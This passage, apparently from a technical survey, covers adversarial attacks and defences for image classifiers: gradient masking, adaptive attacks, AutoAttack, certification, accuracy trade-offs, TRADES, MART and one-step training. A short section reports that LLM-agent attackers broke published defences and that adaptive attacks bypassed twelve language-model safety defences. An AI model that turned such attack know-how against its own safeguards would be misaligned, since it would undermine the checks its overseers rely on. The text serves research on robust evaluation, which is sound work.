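They needed only a few techniques. If a defence included a step with no useful derivative, they used the real step in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If a defence was randomised, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table compares some of the original claims with the accuracy that remained after these attacks.

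| Defence | Data | Original claim | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

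The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims. The method uses an ordinary network with nothing added to block or randomise the gradient. Attacks on it succeed on some images and fail on others, as expected when the attack works and the network is partly robust. Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs themselves. Training on multi-step attacks probably also helps prevent the masking seen with one-step training.

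Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The combination kept 30% accuracy under attack, about 17 percentage points less than PGD training alone. The training used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it didn't include the strong adversarial examples later used to test the network.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018 as an improvement on PGD training for ImageNet. Logits are a network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities. The method penalises the network for giving different logits to an image and its attacked version:

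L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*) )

Here f gives the logits, D measures the distance between them, δ* is the attack, and λ weights the penalty. The claimed accuracy was 27.9% under targeted attacks at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the released network in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own test code lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. Logit pairing had sometimes made the loss bumpier and lower around the original image, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. The developers acknowledged the result and said their published figures came from different models, which they had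 not released.

The formula differs from the min-max objective in ways that may explain the failure. It applies the classification loss to the unaltered image, and the attacked image appears only in the distance term. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that training used targeted attacks, which are a weaker test of a defense than untargeted ones.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to related methods that need less computation. One of these, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. On MNIST, a model trained this way had 70.6% accuracy under PGD with the usual settings. Running PGD for 200 steps instead of 40, with larger steps and 10,000 random restarts, reduced this to 5.0%.

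They also tested whether pairing adds anything to adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Data | Share of attacked images in training | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All | 88.0% | 85.7% |
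| CIFAR-10 | Half | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped when half of the training images were unaltered, but it did not reliably help when the network trained only on attacked images. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or less mean little. Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that part of the remaining gain came from masking.

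### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers used.

Evaluations often used an attack that optimised the wrong objective. One defence combined several adversarially trained detectors, one per class, and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its developers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score equally can achieve this without changing the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and pushed its score above the others. At a setting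 that rejected 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of standard PGD training. They had expected this defence to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so each gradient is valid only in a very small region. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations reduced an adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. A third defence, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. A version combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone.

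As with thermometer encoding, adding a component to an adversarially trained network made the network easier to attack. A developer who adds such a component therefore needs to use an attack that works against it both during training and in the final test.

Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as a standard test, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops one particular attack. The same problem has since appeared in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed twelve such defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

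### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, and two experts may get different results. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It has four parts:

1. A version of PGD maximises cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, returning each time to the best image so far.
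2. The same search uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The loss in the second part avoids the scaling problem described above. In its basic form, it subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes from the correct class's score, then divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

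AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Using different attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that had no random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%.

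RobustBench accepts only models on which AutoAttack is likely to be reliable. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop during classification. Each entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network with the organisers, who run the test. The organisers accept some entries temporarily without the network and mark them as unverified. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower robust accuracy. RobustBench describes standard and adaptive tests as complementary.

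AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a k-Winners-Take-All network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.40%. The hand-designed attack on the same defence had reduced accuracy to almost zero, so AutoAttack detected the problem but understated it.

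### Are the benchmark's attacks realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple detector would catch the altered images in practice. Their detector computes the strength of each spatial frequency in an image and passes the result to a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees.

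In tests by Lorenz and colleagues on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended network every time, but a detector caught every altered image in the test sample. The detector missed 53% of images from DeepFool and 43% from the Carlini-Wagner attack, two methods that look for the smallest change that will fool the network. AutoAttack was still detectable when limited to smaller changes, and detection became easier at higher image resolutions. The researchers worry that an unrealistically strong benchmark could discourage work on defences that would be useful in practice.

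However, the attacks in their experiment took no account of the detector. AutoAttack's PGD components are designed to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, not to evade detection. Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded two other detectors by including them in the attack's objective. One was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the adapted attack fooled the classifier every time without being detected once. This doesn't show that the frequency detector would fail in the same way, but its results against attacks that ignore it are not evidence that it would withstand attacks designed to evade it.

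The networks in the experiment had also had no adversarial training. A change much smaller than 8/255 usually fools such a network, so an attack that uses the full budget is easier to detect than it needs to be. RobustBench tests whether adversarial examples exist within the budget, regardless of whether they can be detected. The objection is stronger as a warning about what the score means in use. Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee safety in the real world.

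### Agents that attack published defences

Tramèr and colleagues argued that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do some of this work. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

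The agent that broke the most published defences, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent running the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but fewer published defences. Much of the difficulty was in getting the software to work. Even the best agent got only 31 of the published defences running in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 written in an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models could have seen in training, but Carlini and colleagues found that supplying the attack paper did not significantly help.

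These rates are for models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In language-model security, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed stronger attacks than any of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. Conventional tools also automate the checks for a failed attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model for gradient masking and for suspicious differences between white-box and black-box results before running the full evaluation.

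### Guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so no future attack within the budget can reduce the network's accuracy on the test set below it.

Robustness is simplest to prove for a linear classifier like the one in the previous section. Its worst margin under a budget of 0.1 was 0.45. Because this is positive, no permitted attack can change the answer. For deep networks, certification methods usually calculate a conservative limit on how far the scores can move. If the limit is too conservative, the proof fails even when the network is robust. Mosbach and colleagues note that the resulting bounds on robustness are usually too low to be useful unless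 the network is trained to raise them.

The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certification can nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for certification at a budget of 0.3. Its developers had measured 96.38% robust accuracy, AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the certified figure was 93.32%. The true value must lie between the last two, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, certified defences in 2020 could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training at large budgets.

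Randomized smoothing obtains certificates for large networks by changing how they classify. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64, enough to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The proof works because a small shift of the image leaves the cloud of noisy copies largely overlapping the old one, which limits how many votes can change. Since p comes from a finite sample, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

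The certificate is much weaker against L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ attack of size 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the certificate covers that length only if the winning class gets more than 99.97% of the votes.

SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses adversarial training to raise p. It draws several noise samples, averages the probabilities that the network gives to the correct class across them, and searches for the perturbation that most reduces this average, whereas an ordinary PGD attack would target the underlying network on a single image. It then trains the network on the perturbed image with the noise added. The certificate still comes from the formula for R, so it remains valid even if the attack in training was weak, although p, and therefore the certified radius, would be smaller than it could have been.

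## The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and training losses that limit it

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training raised the wide CIFAR-10 network's error rate on these images from 4.8% to 12.7%.

### The size of the loss

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what the same architecture achieves after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with published accuracies of ordinary networks. Bunzel found a figure for the exact architecture of 90 models, used a related architecture as a proxy for 94, and found no match for the other two.

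| Data and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |

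For CIFAR-100, the exact-match figure is more reliable, although it covers only ten models. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure *VanillaBench* gives for that architecture on CIFAR-10. A comparable ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. At least one comparison therefore seems to use the proxy's CIFAR-10 accuracy instead of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, which would inflate the average of 17.5 points.

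Other choices make the loss look smaller. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ group were trained on extra data, which raises their clean accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although the same software library also offers versions trained with a better one.

The few robust models that are more accurate than their matched ordinary models lead by at most 0.4 points. The mean gap between robust models and the best ordinary model of any architecture ranges from 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 under L2 to 29.5 points on CIFAR-100. The loss has shrunk over time on ImageNet, where the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year in the ranking. The best ordinary model reaches 91.0%.

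### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The input also has many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

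Suppose there are 100 weak features and η = 0.3. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the mean of the average is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can subtract 0.6y from every weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the accuracy of the average falls to 0.13%. The same attack on the strong feature turns a 1 into 0.4, which leaves the sign unchanged, so a classifier that uses the strong feature alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

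No way of combining the features avoids this choice. Consider an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature. After the attack, its weak features look exactly like those of a −1 example, so the classifier cannot distinguish it from an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. If the classifier follows the strong feature in such cases, it gets the attacked example right and the unattacked one wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

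More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution. More features make the attack easier. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average is as accurate as before, but the attacker needs a budget of only 0.06.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method determines which features a linear classifier uses. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η = 0.4), ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

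### Patterns that people do not notice

Photographs contain useful but fragile patterns too, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

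It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features, while adversarial training penalises it for doing so.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class t, used a small targeted attack to make an ordinary network classify the image as t, and labelled the attacked image t. A picture that people still see as a dog might have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

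| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

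The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like to people would classify real dogs as cats, and its accuracy would be close to zero. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh showed that with random targets, a small amount of information from robust features can leak into the new labels. Leakage can't explain the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets, because any leaked robust features would lead the network to the wrong class.

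In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images was considerably robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, a network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

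Shared non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the apparently mislabelled images. Attacks designed against the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. But not all adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and a network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to real images.

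### Could a network be both accurate and robust?

Yang and colleagues dispute that the data make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. If images from different classes always differ by more than twice the perturbation budget, no altered image can be within the budget of two classes, so a function exists that classifies every permitted version of every image correctly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that four image datasets meet this condition. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not meet it, because the attack makes examples of one class look like examples of the other.

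Small perturbations don't affect human vision, which is another argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore.

Pang and colleagues blame the trade-off partly on how researchers define robust error. The min-max objective requires the network to give x + δ the label of x, even where the correct label has changed. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive from each interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring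 interval. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, so it counts as more robust.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes a measure called SCORE, which compares the network's output at x + δ with the true class probabilities at x + δ. Under this measure, the perfect classifier in the toy problem has no robust error. For photographs, the true probabilities are unknown, so training can only approximate them. A change of 8/255 rarely alters what a picture shows, so the old definition is usually more reasonable for photographs than for the toy problem.

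Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of data distributions that all allow perfect robust accuracy. A simple algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate linear classifier for any of them, but learning a robust one takes more data. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) cites a result by Raghunathan and colleagues that infinite data could eliminate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. That result is compatible with the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns a distribution where no accurate and robust classifier exists. On balance, the image benchmarks probably permit much better models than anyone has trained, and the accuracy losses that Bunzel measured are due more to current data and methods than to a fixed limit.

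### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues designed a training loss that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They start by splitting robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In its usual form, the loss for one image is

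L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f gives the class probabilities and x′ is any permitted altered version of x. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. It penalises the network for changing its answer when the image changes slightly. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance.

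For example, suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked image. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. PGD training uses only the attacked image, so its loss would be 0.51.

TRADES also changes the attack by using PGD to find the image that maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy, so the attack doesn't need the correct label. PGD starts from a tiny random perturbation of x, because at x the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero.

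The TRADES loss resembles adversarial logit pairing, a defense that longer attacks broke almost completely. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked a TRADES network with 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20, its accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. The difference is probably that TRADES trains on inputs chosen to maximize its own penalty, while logit pairing trained on targeted attacks.

They compared wide CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.031:

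| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

On a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised PGD-20 accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. Most of the gain came between 0.1 and 1, where PGD-20 accuracy rose 18 points and clean accuracy fell 4. Between 1 and 5, PGD-20 accuracy rose only 6 more points, while clean accuracy fell another 5. TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which the attackers saw only the labels that each model returned.

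Part of the advantage of TRADES and other later methods over PGD training came from other training choices. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* discusses a finding by Rice and colleagues that PGD training can match almost all of these methods if the developer stops it at the right time. The published comparisons also used different weight decay, and different batch normalisation settings during the attack.

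### MART

Networks misclassify some training images even without an attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, investigated whether these images matter more than others. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, and it misclassified 13% of its clean training images. They then retrained it in several ways, treating either these images or an equally large set of correctly classified ones differently from the rest.

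Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed reduced robustness drastically, but leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. Replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference. Adding a divergence penalty like the one in TRADES improved robustness, and it helped more on the misclassified images.

MART, the method they built from these findings, therefore gives the penalty more weight where the network is doing badly:

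BCE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here x′ is an ordinary PGD attack, p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image, and λ is a fixed weight. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses λ = 6, following the original paper. BCE, short for boosted cross-entropy, adds a second term to the usual loss:

BCE = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − largest wrong-class probability at x′)

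The extra term penalizes the probability given to the most likely wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 on the attacked image and a single wrong class has the other 0.4, both terms are 0.51, and the BCE is 1.02.

With λ = 6, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the penalty's weight is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. If that probability is 0.3, the weight is 4.2. TRADES with β = 6 would use a weight of 6 in both cases. Unlike TRADES, MART applies its classification loss only to the attacked image. It rewards a correct answer on the clean image only by reducing the penalty's weight as p_y(x) rises.

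This may explain why MART loses more clean accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues retrained all of these methods for their 2026 paper. The table shows their averages over three runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is their own method, Robust Alignment.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 51.9% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
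| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 53.5% | 47.9% |

On this network, MART is 2.5 points better than PGD training under PGD-100 but no better under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 5 points lower. On a wider network and a harder dataset, CIFAR-100, MART reached 28.0% under AutoAttack, against 27.3% for PGD training, but its clean accuracy was 56.8%, against 60.0%. TRADES beats PGD training by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack, compared with nearly ten points for TRADES with β = 6 in the 2019 results.

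### Smaller perturbations near the boundary

Robust Alignment starts from a different group of images, those that the network classifies correctly but only barely. Wang, Ye and colleagues identified them as clean images that an attack of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could make the network misclassify. Reducing or removing the perturbation on these images during training had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust.

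Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary make the boundary more complicated without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. However, in this experiment they left misclassified training images unperturbed, which Wang, Zou and colleagues had found harmful. The result might differ for a network trained on attacks against every image.

The method reduces the perturbation on boundary images to a fixed fraction of its usual size and adds a second term to the loss. For each image, it creates two ordinary variations, such as different crops, attacks both, and blends the attacked images in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The second term trains the network to produce an output for this blended image that matches the blend of its outputs on the two unattacked variations. This is meant to make the network's internal response change gradually as the image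 changes, rather than force it to treat all altered versions as identical.

Compared with PGD training in the table, Robust Alignment gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. On a wider network, the gains are 0.05 and 0.8 points. Both measures improve, but the gains are small compared with the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison, 9 points above Robust Alignment.

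### Combining robust and ordinary networks

A developer can also train two networks, one robust and one ordinary, and take a weighted average of their class probabilities, with weights of, say, 0.6 for the robust network and 0.4 for the ordinary one. On a clean image, the robust network might assign a probability of 0.50 to a wrong class and 0.40 to the correct one, while the ordinary network assigns 0.98 to the correct class. The correct class then has the highest weighted average.

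Under attack, the ordinary network may put all of its probability on a wrong class, which adds 0.4 to that class's combined score. The combination is still correct if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the margin is smaller, the attack succeeds even when the robust network is right. The combination therefore works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers and less confident in its wrong ones. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, transforms the robust network's scores to widen this gap in confidence, without retraining either network.

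Among the CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ group of *VanillaBench*, MixedNUTS comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. It reaches 95.2%, which is 4.27 points lower. MixedNUTS has to run two networks for every image, and a fair test must attack their combined output.

### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on ordinary test images when there are few training images. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found this improvement with small subsets, especially on MNIST. In that case, the attacked images act as extra training examples from which the network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. As the training set grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

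AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, improves accuracy on clean images even when the network trains on the full ImageNet training set. Attacked images produce different activations from clean ones, so a batch normalisation layer that averages over both fits neither well. AdvProp uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shares all other parameters between them. After training, the developer discards the layers for attacked images, which leaves shared parameters trained on both kinds of image and normalisation fitted to clean ones.

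AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, by 0.7 points, and the gain was larger on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. The method uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy rather than to resist attackers, so these gains don't show that a network can have both high clean accuracy and strong white-box robustness.

### Uneven robustness and leaked training data

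Accuracy can differ greatly between classes, which an average does not show. In 2021, Xu and colleagues reported that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93% of clean car images and 67% of car images under a PGD attack at 8/255, but only 65% and 17% of cat images. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of cat images cannot be the reason. Cats look more like other classes, such as dogs, which probably leaves less room for a decision boundary that stays more than the perturbation budget away from both. Zhao and colleagues list this unevenness, which researchers usually call a fairness problem, among the four main challenges for adversarial training. A developer who needs protection for one class, such as pedestrians, should therefore measure robust accuracy for that class separately.

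Adversarial training can also make a network reveal more about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has an image tries to determine whether the network was trained on it. In the simplest method, the attacker guesses that it was if the network's confidence is above a threshold, because networks tend to be more confident on images from their training data. Adversarial training fits the network to a whole region around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the trained network and can widen the gap in confidence between training images and new ones.

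Song, Shokri and Mittal measured this leak in 2019 by the attacker's advantage, which is how much more accurate the attacker's guesses are than random ones. The advantage was up to 4.5 times as large for adversarially robust networks as for undefended ones. The leak matters most when the training set is sensitive. If a hospital trained a network only on scans of patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's scan was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

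## Cheaper training with one-step attacks

PGD training is slow because it runs several attack steps on every batch before each weight update. Much of the research on adversarial training has therefore tried to get similar robustness from a single attack step.

### The cost of K attack steps

A forward pass runs a batch through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass computes gradients of that loss. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch. Each attack step needs another pair, so training with K attack steps needs K + 1. With batches of 128 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches, which gives these totals:

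| Attack steps | Pairs of passes per batch | Per epoch | In 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 391 | 39,100 |
| K = 1 | 2 | 782 | 78,200 |
| K = 7 | 8 | 3,128 | 312,800 |
| K = 10 | 11 | 4,301 | 430,100 |

With ten-step PGD, measured training time rises less than elevenfold. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network took 24.2 hours to train with ten-step PGD and 2.7 hours with ordinary training, a ratio of 9. For the smaller ResNet-18 the ratio was only 4, probably because loading data and other fixed work took up more of the time.

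### Free adversarial training

One backward pass can produce the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the input together. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both. Their method does the following:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the batch and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use the gradient for θ to take a training step.
3. Use the gradient for the input to add ε · sign(gradient) to δ, and clip δ to the budget.
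4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then keep δ as the starting point for the next batch.

The number of epochs is divided by m, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training. However, δ is always slightly out of date because it is computed with the parameters from before the latest training step. When a new batch starts, δ also comes from different images. Repeating the batch lets the attack adapt to its images, but too many repeats lower clean accuracy.

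On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues matched PGD-7 training in about a seventh of the time:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

Free training also produced an ImageNet network in under 50 hours on four GPUs, with 43.4% accuracy under PGD-100 at 2/255. At 4/255, Free training reached 31.8%, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Free training of a much larger network almost closed this accuracy gap, but it took 2.4 times as long as for the smaller network, which removed most of the time saved.

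### Fast adversarial training

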